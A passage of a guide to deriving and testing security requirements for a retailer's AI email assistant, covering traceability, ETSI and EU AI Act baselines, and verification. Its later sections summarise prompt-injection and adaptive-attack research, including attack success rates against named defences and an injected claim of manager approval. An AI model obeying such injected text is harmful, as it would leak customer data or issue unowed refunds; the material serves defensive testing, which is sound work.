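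*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides security work among eight roles, from business stakeholder to specialist security engineer. The paper applies its framework to a pedestrian-detection system and evaluates how security measures affect the system's performance. The list of roles is useful for checking that each requirement has an owner, although it seems to have swapped two entries, assigning knowledge of adversarial machine learning to data engineers and secure data ingestion to data scientists.

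All three works propose methods, and none studied a sample of teams to count how many of the teams' requirements a tester could use. They give reasons to expect problems when one group hands work to another, but they do not measure how common those problems are.

### The columns of the trace

The trace is the practical answer to that trouble, because it puts the work of the different groups in one row. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a traceability matrix as a record that links requirements upward to the needs behind them and downward to the implementation. A version for AI security needs these columns:

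| Column | What to enter | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and lifecycle phase | The entry from the inventory | "The model", when the team means its weights or its permissions |
| Threat | The register entry, with catalogue numbers and editions | A number without an edition |
| Risk | The rating before and after treatment, and the kind of evidence behind it | An opinion that looks like a measurement |
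| Outcome | The Cybersecurity Framework subcategory and the wanted result | The subcategory alone |
| Control | The SP 800-53 number, who provides the control, and what it leaves uncovered | "Inherited", with no check that it covers the AI parts |
| Requirement | An identifier, a version and the exact sentence | A paraphrase that drifts from the original |
| Form | Behavioural or containment | A behavioural limit standing alone against an intolerable harm |
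| Trust assumptions | Each assumption, and who checks it | An empty cell |
| Acceptance criterion | The method, the number of attempts and the pass mark | A pass mark chosen after the test |
| Result | The date, the outcome and the versions of the model, prompt and software | A pass for a model that has since changed |
| Owner | The person or supplier responsible for meeting the requirement | A department |
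| Decision record | A link to the trade-off, if there was one | A reason that only one employee remembers |

One requirement often addresses several risks, and one risk often needs several requirements. For instance, the order service's limit addresses both the malicious email and the mistyped order number. It is best to give each risk and requirement its own identifier, use one row for each link between them, and store the full wording in one place. If people copy the wording into several rows, they will eventually correct some copies and miss others.

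Citations of standards need edition numbers, as citations of threat catalogues do. A third edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering*, is at the committee-draft stage and will replace the 2018 text, so a trace that cites only "29148" may later point to different wording.

A spreadsheet is enough for a system of the retailer's size, and its filters can find most gaps, such as a risk above the tolerance that has no requirement. Rows with a requirement, a control and an owner but no acceptance criterion are the hardest to spot, because they look finished. The team should either write the test or mark the row as untested, so that nobody counts it as protection.

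## Checking the result against published baseline requirements

Suppose a customer finds somebody else's address in a reply from the retailer and wants to report it. The trace has no requirement for who reads that report or how soon. The earlier steps would not have produced one, because every row in the trace starts from a threat, and a customer who is trying to help isn't a threat.

*Baseline requirements*, which are published minimum sets meant for every AI system in their scope, are good at catching this kind of omission. They are different from the control baselines in SP 800-53. But they are written without knowledge of the retailer's order database, so none of them limits whose orders the assistant may read. Comparing a baseline with the derived list can expose gaps in both.

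### Adopting a baseline or deriving a list

A small company might reasonably want to skip the derivation and adopt a published baseline in full. This takes far less work, because other people have already debated the contents. Buyers can also compare suppliers more easily by asking each for evidence on the same numbered provision, and an auditor who has checked ten companies against one text knows what good evidence looks like. A team that writes its own requirements can unintentionally choose ones its system already meets.

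Deriving requirements is useful because a published baseline has to fit everybody. ETSI requires developers and operators to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This requirement doesn't specify an attacker or a threshold, so two auditors could disagree about whether the retailer's classifier meets it. A derived requirement specifies both, and its row in the trace records why it exists, which helps when somebody proposes removing it to save money.

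Ee and colleagues make a similar point about the AI RMF. They would pair it with a threat-based approach because it may not show how attackers could get around a developer's defences. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, all require a risk assessment without prescribing how to do one. The paper offers its own taxonomy as a remedy, so it may overstate the gap. Still, the retailer did have to take its rating method from SP 800-30.

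In practice the two approaches overlap, because ETSI's baseline itself requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage risks, so a company can't honestly conform without doing part of the derivation. For a chatbot that knows only a shop's opening hours, the baseline and a short list of threats are probably enough. If a system can read customers' records or make decisions about people, the team should derive its requirements and then check them against the baseline. Deriving them first is better because a team that starts with the baseline may copy its provisions and then look for threats to justify them.

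### The ETSI baseline

ETSI EN 304 223 grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025, and one of its definitions still refers to "the voluntary Code". ETSI issued a technical specification that April and adopted the European standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

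The standard has 13 principles, which ETSI divides into 72 numbered provisions, counting sub-provisions. Of these, 49 contain at least one requirement ("shall"), and the other 23 contain only recommendations ("should").

| Phase | Principles, in brief | With a "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 staff awareness; 2 secure design; 3 threats and risks; 4 human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
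| Development | 5 assets; 6 infrastructure; 7 supply chain; 8 documentation; 9 testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10 communication with end-users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11 updates; 12 monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13 disposal | 2 | 0 |

ETSI is much stricter about building a system than about monitoring it afterwards. For example, operators *shall* log what the system and its users do (5.4.2-1), but they only *should* analyse those logs for anomalies and breaches (5.4.2-2). A company could meet every monitoring requirement with logs that nobody reads. The retailer's derived requirement goes well beyond ETSI's baseline because it alerts a person when one email leads to queries about several customers.

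Another "shall" provision (5.1.3-1.2) requires developers to manage the risk from functions a system doesn't need, such as a model's ability to read images when the system uses only text. The retailer dropped the threat of instructions hidden in images because its assistant accepts only text, so this provision is a good reason to confirm that image input is switched off.

Besides developers, system operators and data custodians, ETSI defines two groups whom those parties should inform and protect. *End-users* are employees and consumers who use the system. The retailer's employees who approve drafts are clearly end-users, but the customers who send the emails are harder to place. ETSI oddly defines the other group, *affected entities*, as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which doesn't fit a customer whose address has leaked. The classification matters because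 operators must tell end-users how the system will use and store their data (5.3.1-1). The retailer should treat its customers as end-users for this purpose.

None of the provisions mentions prompt injection by name. ETSI mentions it in the introduction, but the provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive facts about training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference as its examples. A team that modelled only those examples would miss the retailer's highest-rated risk. ETSI also cites the 2023 edition of NIST's AI 100-2.

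Two companion documents help with interpretation. ETSI TR 104 128 is a guide with implementation examples, and ETSI TS 104 216 explains how to assess a system's conformance to the provisions. ETSI doesn't require either for conformance, but an auditor may well work from TS 104 216, so the team should read it before deciding what evidence to keep.

### The gap check

The team goes through the baseline one provision at a time:

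1. Decide whether the provision applies, based on the party it addresses and any condition it contains.
2. Split it into single duties.
3. For each duty, look for a row in the trace whose test would produce the evidence. Similar wording isn't enough.
4. Mark the provision as covered, covered in part or missing.
5. Close each gap with a new requirement, or record the reason for leaving it open and the change that would reopen the question.

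Here is the result for three of ETSI's requirements:

| Provision | Duty, in brief | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6 | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess their risks | Covered | The trace has a risk rating and a tested limit for each system the assistant can reach |
| 5.2.3-3 | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Covered in part | The supplier gives 30 days' access to a new model, but nobody has to test it |
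| 5.2.2-4 | Publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy | Missing | No threat in the register leads to this duty |

The first result holds only while the list of permissions is complete. If the retailer later lets the assistant search old emails, the provision goes back to "covered in part" until the team has rated and limited that access too.

The gap in 5.2.3-3 is a side effect of good design. The retailer's prompt injection test bypasses the language model and sends queries straight to the order service, so it doesn't reveal anything about a new model's behaviour. That is fine for protecting order records, but a new model might start promising refunds that nobody owes. The team could add this requirement:

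> When the supplier offers a new version of the language model, the release script shall keep the assistant on the current version until the new one has answered 300 varied test emails with at most eight wrong refund promises.

The retailer already uses eight failures in 300 as the pass mark for its classifier, and this supports a limit of about 5%. The script can wait only as long as the supplier keeps the current version running, so the team has to finish within the 30 days. If the retailer also wants to repeat the supplier's own evaluations, the contract has to provide for it.

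A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a weakness and what to expect in return. The retailer may already have one for its website, but the people who read its reports might dismiss "your assistant told me a stranger's address" as a customer service complaint. A suitable requirement would be: "When anyone reports a suspected weakness in the assistant or the classifier, the security manager shall reply within five working days." The team should also add the underlying threat to the register: a known flaw stays open because the warning never reached anyone who could fix it.

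Some provisions won't apply. ETSI requires developers to document where they obtained public training data (5.2.4-2), but the retailer trains its classifier on its own emails. The team can record this as the reason for excluding the provision and revisit the decision if the retailer buys or downloads training examples.

The retailer should be slower to dismiss a provision because of its wording. For example, provision 5.2.2-2 requires developers who offer an API to outside customers to limit attacks made through it, perhaps by restricting how often someone can query the model. The retailer has no public API, but the register already lists extraction by email. The provision therefore addresses a threat the retailer has, through a channel ETSI didn't mention, even though a literal reader would mark it as not applicable.

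Checking against a baseline will often reveal missing duties towards people. Ten of ETSI's 72 provisions fall under the principles on staff awareness and communication with end-users, and a derivation that starts from assets is unlikely to produce them. The retailer would probably have missed the duty to tell end-users before it updates a model (5.2.3-4). For the classifier, this means sending employees a short notice every month.

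The team should then look for derived requirements that match no published provision. Such a requirement, like the test for suspicious phrases in honest claims, usually exists because the system is unusual in that respect, so the lack of a match is no reason to delete it.

### The cybersecurity duty in the EU AI Act

ETSI's baseline is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding. Providers of *high-risk* AI systems in the European Union also have a legal duty. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. The retailer's assistant and refund classifier are probably not high-risk, but a model that judged whether the retailer's customers could afford to pay in instalments probably would be.

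Article 15(5), available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, output or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

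The reference to unauthorised third parties makes this narrower than the retailer's register. An employee who marks a friend's false claims as honest is neither unauthorised nor clearly a third party. A mistyped order number isn't an attack and would come under Article 15(4), which covers errors and faults.

The EU AI Act deals with errors under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity, which can confuse technical staff. As Nolte et al. explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an attacker caused them. A data scientist might therefore file an evasion test under robustness when it is evidence for the cybersecurity duty. Nolte et al. also found shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects, and wrote their analysis partly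 to help those drafting the standards.

#### When the duty begins

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the wording of Article 15 alone. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring.
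- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, listed in Annex I. Machinery follows a separate route, with equivalent rules due under the machinery regulation by the same date.

The rules apply to a system that was on the market before its compliance date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A provider that retrains its model every month should get legal advice before relying on the exemption for older systems.

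The Omnibus also adds to the AI Act a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. If a high-risk system falls under that law and meets its conditions, the AI Act treats the system as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. A provider should check whether this rule applies before starting a second set of paperwork.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

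Legal wording such as "where appropriate" leaves a provider to guess what a regulator will accept. *Harmonised standards* are meant to reduce this guesswork. Once the EU has published such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standard intended for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC.

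The draft's clauses form a derivation much like the one used here:

| Step in this derivation | Place in prEN 18282 |
|---|---|
| System boundary, lifecycle phases and assets | Clause 6, relevant circumstances; Annex D, AI-specific assets |
| Threats | Clause 7, vulnerabilities, followed by clause 8, threats |
| Risk ratings | Clause 9, including risk acceptance |
| Security outcomes | Clause 5.3, required outcomes |
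| Controls | Clause 10, measures |
| Written requirements | No separate clause |
| Comparison with baselines | No separate clause |
| Tests | Clause 11 |
| The trace | Clause 12, documentation |

The main difference in order is that vulnerabilities come before threats. Anyone could see from the retailer's original diagram that the assistant could read every order, even without knowing any published attacks. Starting from such weaknesses can therefore reveal problems that no catalogue lists yet. But every system has many weaknesses, and a team needs to know the threats to tell which ones matter. The draft has clauses linking the two lists, so a team that moves back and forth between them should reach much the same result whichever list it starts with. A provider of a high-risk system could add a "vulnerability" column to its trace and reuse most of the rows for clause 12.

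The word "control" needs more care. In SP 800-53 it covers any safeguard. CEN and CENELEC use it for only one of the five kinds of measure in the Act, the kind that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. Clause 10 applies all five kinds to each of the Act's five problems, which makes a grid of 25 cells. Even a company outside the Act can use the grid to look for gaps. The retailer's row for data poisoning might read:

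| Kind of measure | At the retailer |
|---|---|
| Prevent | A second person confirms any change to an old refund verdict |
| Detect | The release script tests each new classifier with suspicious phrases |
| Respond | The script blocks a classifier that fails |
| Resolve | The team restores an earlier version |
| Control | Employees check receipts even for claims that the classifier accepts |

The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Forged sender addresses would therefore be out of scope, though the retailer must detect them to protect order records. Judging from the contents list, generative AI threats take up only about one of the roughly 12 pages on measures, with no separate headings for the five kinds. The draft does define direct and indirect prompt injection.

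CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their members for comment on 7 May 2026. The German edition, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), was open for comments until 15 July. The catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* lists a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, but the wider programme has missed earlier deadlines. The standards for high-risk systems were due in April 2025 and then in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management. Conforming to either EN 304 223 or the draft therefore currently gives no presumption of compliance with Article 15(5).

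In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards. After a positive enquiry, they can skip the formal vote and leave members' comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already reported. A provider with a December 2027 deadline can't sensibly wait for a perfect text. It can start with the circumstances, threats and risks now, since the Act calls for solutions that suit them. It can then adjust the measures and tests when the final standard appears.

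### What studies of coverage can show

Researchers have tried to measure what the published frameworks leave out, but the scores depend heavily on which list they compare the frameworks with, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study of multi-agent systems.

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) checks five frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Framework, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, against causes of failure when public bodies adopt AI. The frameworks covered supply chain exposure and data sovereignty best. The paper concludes that none of them addresses alert fatigue, a lack of governance, "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without approval) or "speed asymmetry" (adoption moving faster than governance).

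The scoring isn't reliable enough to rank the frameworks. The paper gives the AI RMF partial credit for speed asymmetry, then lists speed asymmetry among the causes that no framework addresses. It justifies the partial credit by citing GV.OC-04, an identifier from the Cybersecurity Framework. The scorer seems to have confused the two frameworks' Govern functions.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) checks 480 AI incidents for public evidence that the organisations had complied with three frameworks. In 77.1% of the incidents, it found no public evidence of the monitoring after release that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. The paper acknowledges that companies may monitor a system without publishing anything about it. Article 72 also did not yet apply to anyone when the paper appeared in May 2026.

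In the study, 48.8% of the incidents showed high alignment with the AI RMF, but largely because organisations had withdrawn the system afterwards. A company could score well by shutting down a chatbot that a more careful company would have fixed before release. The study is better evidence of how little organisations disclose after an incident than of what the frameworks cover.

A team can still use such studies to find topics that its own list and the baseline both lack. For the retailer, a good candidate is shadow AI, the tools that employees bring in themselves. The derivation began by drawing a boundary around a system the company knew it had, and no ETSI provision deals directly with shadow AI. If the manager on duty switches off the assistant on a busy Monday, employees have to answer from templates while the queue grows, and one of them may paste a customer's email and order details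 into the chatbot they use at home. The register should list this as a threat to the order records, with "employee" as the actor. A ban alone is unlikely to prevent it if the templates are too slow to use.

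## Verifying the requirements and revising them

After the gap check, every row of the retailer's trace should have a requirement and an acceptance criterion. The team then has to run the tests, and someone with the power to stop the launch has to judge the results. Results don't stay valid for long, because the classifier changes every month, the supplier replaces its language model and attackers get better tools. The team also needs to know which tests to repeat and when.

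### Matching the evidence to the requirement

The evidence has to match what the requirement limits. People tend to choose a kind of test they already know, such as a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), which may not include any malicious emails even when the requirement concerns them.

| What the requirement limits | Example at the retailer | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
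| Settings | The assistant's account has no access to payroll | Inspection of the live account | Whether someone changes it tomorrow |
| Ordinary software | The order service refuses queries about other accounts | Penetration test and code review | How the language model behaves |
| Origin of data and models | Only logged refund claims enter the training set | Provenance records, which show where each item came from and who changed it | Whether a genuine claim is part of a poisoning attempt |
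| Learned behaviour | The classifier catches reworded false claims | Adversarial testing, in which people or software try to make the model fail | Attacks the testers didn't find |
| A supplier's conduct | The supplier doesn't train on customers' emails | A signed attestation, or an outside auditor's report | Whether the statement is still true after an update |
| People's actions | The manager on duty can switch off the assistant within ten minutes | An unannounced drill | Whether the next shift can do it too |

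Attestations are usually the weakest evidence, because the supplier is vouching for itself. DoD wants the file for each system to include the model's source, its training background, scan results and security test results. The retailer can ask for the same things. It can also ask which version the supplier tested and how many attempts the testers had, since suppliers may leave these details out.

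Adversarial testing is the most expensive verification method in the table and the least conclusive. This is another reason to prefer containment requirements, since a penetration test and a code review can verify most of them.

### The testing clause of prEN 18282

Clause 11 of the draft European standard prEN 18282 covers testing. The free sample from CEN and CENELEC includes the clause's headings but not its text. The headings list tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and the exploitation of models or algorithms, followed by "composite and red-team testing". Three other headings are relevant to how a team should write its own tests.

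*Life cycle triggers* suggests that providers will have to test at set points in a system's life, not just once before release. *Attacker knowledge assumptions* comes under adversarial testing. Testers will presumably have to state whether their attacker has the model's weights or sees only its answers, as the retailer did when it specified a fraudster who had seen 20 outcomes. *Acceptance criteria* covers all kinds of test in less than a page, so it is unlikely to contain pass marks for particular attacks, and providers will probably have to set and defend their own.

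No heading covers how many attempts the attacker gets or what tools they use. The text of the clause may cover them, but a team shouldn't wait to find out, because these assumptions can change a result completely.

The draft's introduction also allows alternatives when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. The decision records in the trace are a good place to keep that justification.

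### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

A fixed attack set contains texts written earlier, usually against older models. Developers can train a model on similar texts, and a filter can learn to recognise their wording. A real attacker whose email fails will write a different one.

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking, for *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test set with simulated email, files and other tools. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task, and the data it read contained a planted instruction. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

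Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the tasks in one simulated workplace. They tested the attacks on tasks they had held back, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time, which shows that it worked on more than the examples used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model is now old, so 81% is no guide to current products, but the gap between the two figures should worry anyone who relies on a fixed set.

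Published defences have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. The test was deliberately harsh. The attackers had ample computing power and could see some filters' confidence scores, which a fraudster emailing a retailer can't see.

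A much weaker attacker can also get past defences. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with five main target models. The attacker was a language model that rewrote the planted text for six rounds and learned only whether each version had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where data came from, held up better. They stop untrusted text from determining a consequential action, so rewording the text doesn't help the attacker as long as the rules are correct.

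Protection often made the agent less useful. PIGuard and another filter cut agents' completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. CaMeL reduced it the most on four of the five models, while ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. In *MetaPI* (November 2026), Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested defences in three more realistic environments, one of which simulates customer service. None was consistently both secure and useful.

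A fixed set of attacks can rank products in the wrong order. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with the original attacks and then with up to 64 adapted attempts per task. The original attacks succeeded on 0.59% of tasks against Kimi K2 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5, so a buyer relying on those results would have chosen Kimi K2. After adaptation, attacks succeeded on 95.41% of tasks against Kimi K2 and 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5.

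A low attack success rate is sometimes the result of poor testing. In *RAISED* (2026), a study of a new defence, the adaptive attack software mostly found no successful attack from which it could learn, and the researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness. Testers should therefore run every attack on an undefended copy of the system first, which also shows whether the defence is responsible for the low rate. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any filter tested on it would have appeared highly effective.

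### What adaptive attacks do to a threshold

The requirement "At most 1% of malicious emails shall succeed" is incomplete because the success rate depends on who writes the emails. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rate can vary. In this Google DeepMind study, the attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes on what had worked. In 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a target model take an action unrelated to its task.

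Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust target. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, it resisted 150 attempts in each of the 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, the target resisted in 87 scenarios, and in 66 with the full budget of up to 320 attempts. The same model would therefore pass or fail a 95% requirement depending on the attacker.

These figures don't translate directly into harm. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, and the actions were mostly harmless ones that a model has less reason to refuse. But they make a limit on a language model's behaviour hard to defend unless it specifies the attacker's knowledge, tools and number of attempts. For wrong refund promises, the retailer could write:

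> When an attacker rewrites an email up to 150 times after seeing each draft, the support system shall send a promise of an unowed refund in at most 5% of refund scenarios.

Testers could prepare 60 different scenarios and use the strongest AI model on general sale to rewrite the emails. Employees can't check 9,000 drafts, so the testers would mix only the successful ones into the approval queue. The system passes if no wrong promise gets through in any scenario. Rewrites of one email aren't independent, so each scenario counts as a single attempt, and 60 attempts without a failure support an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate.

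Specifying the attacker as "the strongest model on general sale" makes the test harder every few months. That suits the retailer's own use, but a supplier would be unwise to sign a contract with a limit that keeps tightening. The contract can instead specify one attacking model and a fixed number of attempts, while the retailer runs the harder version separately.

The testers also need a rule for what counts as a successful injection. Wang and colleagues base theirs on what the author of a text has authority to decide. A customer may report that a parcel arrived broken, so a false report is ordinary fraud, which the classifier and the receipt check should catch. But if a customer writes that a manager has approved the refund and the assistant acts on that, the injection has worked, because the customer has no authority to announce the approval. A person should also read a sample of the scored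 results, since Nasr and colleagues found that automated graders can be fooled.

The tests should use the instructions that users actually give the assistant. Many of these are open requests, such as "Deal with this email", which leave the choice of action to the text the agent is reading. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on such requests. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 54.2% for open requests and 17.3% for fully specified ones.

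One threshold for every kind of harm is too coarse. CAISI tried five malicious tasks, from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The average evidently included tasks that rarely worked, and CAISI points out that a rare success may still be the most damaging. The retailer should set separate limits for a wrong delivery date and a wrong refund.

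### An argument that an approver can judge

A folder of 40 test reports doesn't help a manager decide whether to launch. Kapusta and colleagues propose organising the evidence around *assurance claims*, which are statements that the responsible people must have enough confidence in before they approve a system. The *assurance case* is the argument and evidence for a claim. Part of the retailer's case might read:

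- **Claim:** people who email the support address can learn only about orders on their own account.
  - The order service returns only the sender's records. *Evidence:* the test with every type of query, and a code review.
  - The mail server identifies the sender correctly. *Evidence:* a penetration test with forged addresses.
  - The assistant has no other route to customers' data. *Evidence:* an inspection of its live permissions on the day of release.

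These are the trust assumptions from the trace, each with its evidence. The approver can now object to one assumption without disputing the whole launch.

The approver should check whether different pieces of evidence could fail for the same reason. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and similar systems, warns against adding up evidence without this check. In the retailer's case, forged addresses that got past the mail server would undermine both of the first two lines. The paper also recommends recording the model version, the conditions under which the claim holds and the changes that would require new tests.

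Kapusta and colleagues want the team to decide, before any testing, what evidence each claim needs and who will review it. DoD likewise advises developers to agree with the approving official on the evidence required at each stage, since no standard amount suits every system. An assurance case can still mislead, because the people who write it usually want approval. A simple precaution is to ask a colleague outside the project to spend a day looking for flaws in the argument.

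### When a requirement fails

Suppose a new version of the language model makes 14 wrong refund promises in the 300-email test, where the limit is eight. It fails, even though 14 in 300 is 4.7% and the retailer tolerates 5%. A model with a true rate of 7% could plausibly produce the same result, and the limit of eight is meant to exclude such models.

The team can fix the problem by changing the assistant's instructions or the software around the model, and then test with new emails. If the team reuses the old ones, it may only be fitting the system to those emails.

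The organization could restrict the assistant's use, letting it continue to answer questions about deliveries while employees handle every email about money. DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart of the department's new process, includes a comparable option of connecting a system only partly, with isolation and a further risk review.

A team that accepts a risk should record it. When a DoD team can't fix a serious finding before deployment, the official can refuse authorisation or justify the deployment in a tracked plan that describes the remaining risk. At the retailer, the manager's written approval should have an expiry date, because temporary exceptions otherwise tend to become permanent.

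Raising the pass mark to 14 isn't an option. The original limit may have been wrong, but the team should change it only by revisiting the estimate of harm it was based on, and should then run a new test.

### Events that reopen the derivation

Some changes require only a new test, and others send the team back to an earlier step.

| Event | Where the team restarts | What to look up in the trace |
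|---|---|---|
| New model version | Testing | Behavioural requirements, and results for the old version |
| New data source | System boundary and assets | Threats dropped because such data couldn't reach the model |
| New tool or permission | Assets and threats | Rows for the account involved, and assumptions about what it can reach |
| New catalogue entry | Threat selection | Assets that the attack could harm, and dropped threats with the same precondition |
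| Incident | The row that should have prevented it | The requirement, test or assumption that failed. If no such row exists, return to threat selection |

Kapusta and colleagues also propose reassessing a system at regular intervals. For a new model in an approved system, DoD requires an assessment of the model and new scans, but usually not a new authorisation. The system should get a new authorisation if the risk has changed.

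A supplier's version number may not reveal every change. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that an attack on GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted model, stopped working in later measurements. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, which might have been a change by the provider or a difference in the test conditions. A fixed attack set is still useful here, because the team can begin the more expensive tests if the retailer's daily test emails suddenly give different results.

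#### An example: photographs of damaged goods

Suppose the retailer decides to let customers attach photographs to their claims for the language model to read. The team filters the trace for rows that mention images, the model's input or data sent to the supplier, then checks each requirement's test and its trust assumptions.

| Row in the trace | Affected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped threat: instructions hidden in images | Yes | The team dropped it because the assistant accepted only text |
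| Setting that keeps image input off | Yes | The team has to withdraw it |
| Limit on wrong refund promises | Yes | All the test emails were text |
| Contract terms on customers' data | Yes | The supplier will receive pictures of people's homes |
| Limit on which orders the order service returns | No | Its test bypasses the language model, and none of its assumptions concerns images |
| Limit on false claims the classifier misses | No | The classifier will still read only the text |
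| Poisoning check before each classifier release | No | The training data will still be text |

Filtering the rows lets the team leave three of them alone and explain why. Without it, the team would retest everything or, more likely, nothing. But filtering finds only threats that someone has already recorded, and no row covers a customer who sends a faked picture of a broken lamp. To find that threat, the team has to repeat threat selection for the new input.

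### Continuous authorisation and periodic review

An authorisation is a formal decision to let a system operate. Under periodic review, an official examines the evidence at set intervals, and DoD requires a review of security controls at least once a year. Under *continuous authorisation*, the approval lasts as long as monitoring shows that the system still meets its conditions. DoD's requirements for continuous authorisation include continuous monitoring and active cyber defence. In July 2025, DoD officials were still working out the criteria for AI systems. The construct replacing DoD's older risk process relies on automated dashboards and alerts, and lets a watch officer disconnect a system.

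An annual review suits a system that rarely changes. The retailer's classifier changes 12 times a year, so the reviewers would examine one version and miss the other 11. A fault that appeared at a random time would remain for an average of six months before the next review.

Continuous authorisation shortens that delay but costs more. In an invented example, an annual review takes 20 working days, while automated checks take 60 days to build and then one day a week to maintain, or 52 days a year. At $600 a day, the extra 32 days cost about $19,000 a year after the first year. If a faulty classifier missed 15% of false claims instead of 5%, the retailer would lose an extra $16,000 a year on its earlier figures, or $8,000 over six months. Preventing one such fault a year wouldn't pay for the monitoring, but preventing a leak of every customer's address might.

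Some burdens of monitoring are harder to estimate. Somebody has to answer alerts at night, and false alarms wear down that person's patience. DoD also warns that attackers can send queries designed to make monitoring more expensive. An automated check covers only what someone thought to measure, so an alarm triggered by queries about several customers wouldn't reveal a new kind of attack.

For a company of this size, combining the two methods makes more sense than using either alone. Software can inspect the assistant's permissions every day and test each new classifier before release. Adversarial tests can take place after every change of language model and also every quarter, because attackers improve even when the system stays the same. Once a year, people should review the whole derivation, including the threats they dropped.

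### Signs of a stale list

A trace can look complete long after it has stopped describing the system. These signs are easy to check:

- *The results are for another system.* The model, prompt or software version beside a pass is no longer in service.
- *The live permissions don't match the inventory.* Someone has given the assistant access that no row covers.
- *The catalogue editions are old.* The register still cites last year's release of ATLAS.
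- *An accepted risk has passed its expiry date,* or the manager who signed for it has left.
- *Incidents fit no row.* One may be bad luck, but two suggest that the team has misunderstood how people use the system.
- *Employees have a workaround.* If they routinely paste emails into another chatbot, the data-flow diagram is wrong.
- *Every test passes every time.* According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks in early prompt injection benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, though adaptive attacks still worked.

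The organisers of the Gray Swan arena, a public attack competition, held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A company can't match that pace, but it can choose new test material carefully. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes an earlier contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models and broke all of them at least once. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse wasn't true. When the retailer replaces its test emails, it should therefore start with attacks that have recently beaten the most robust models.

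## A complete derivation for one system

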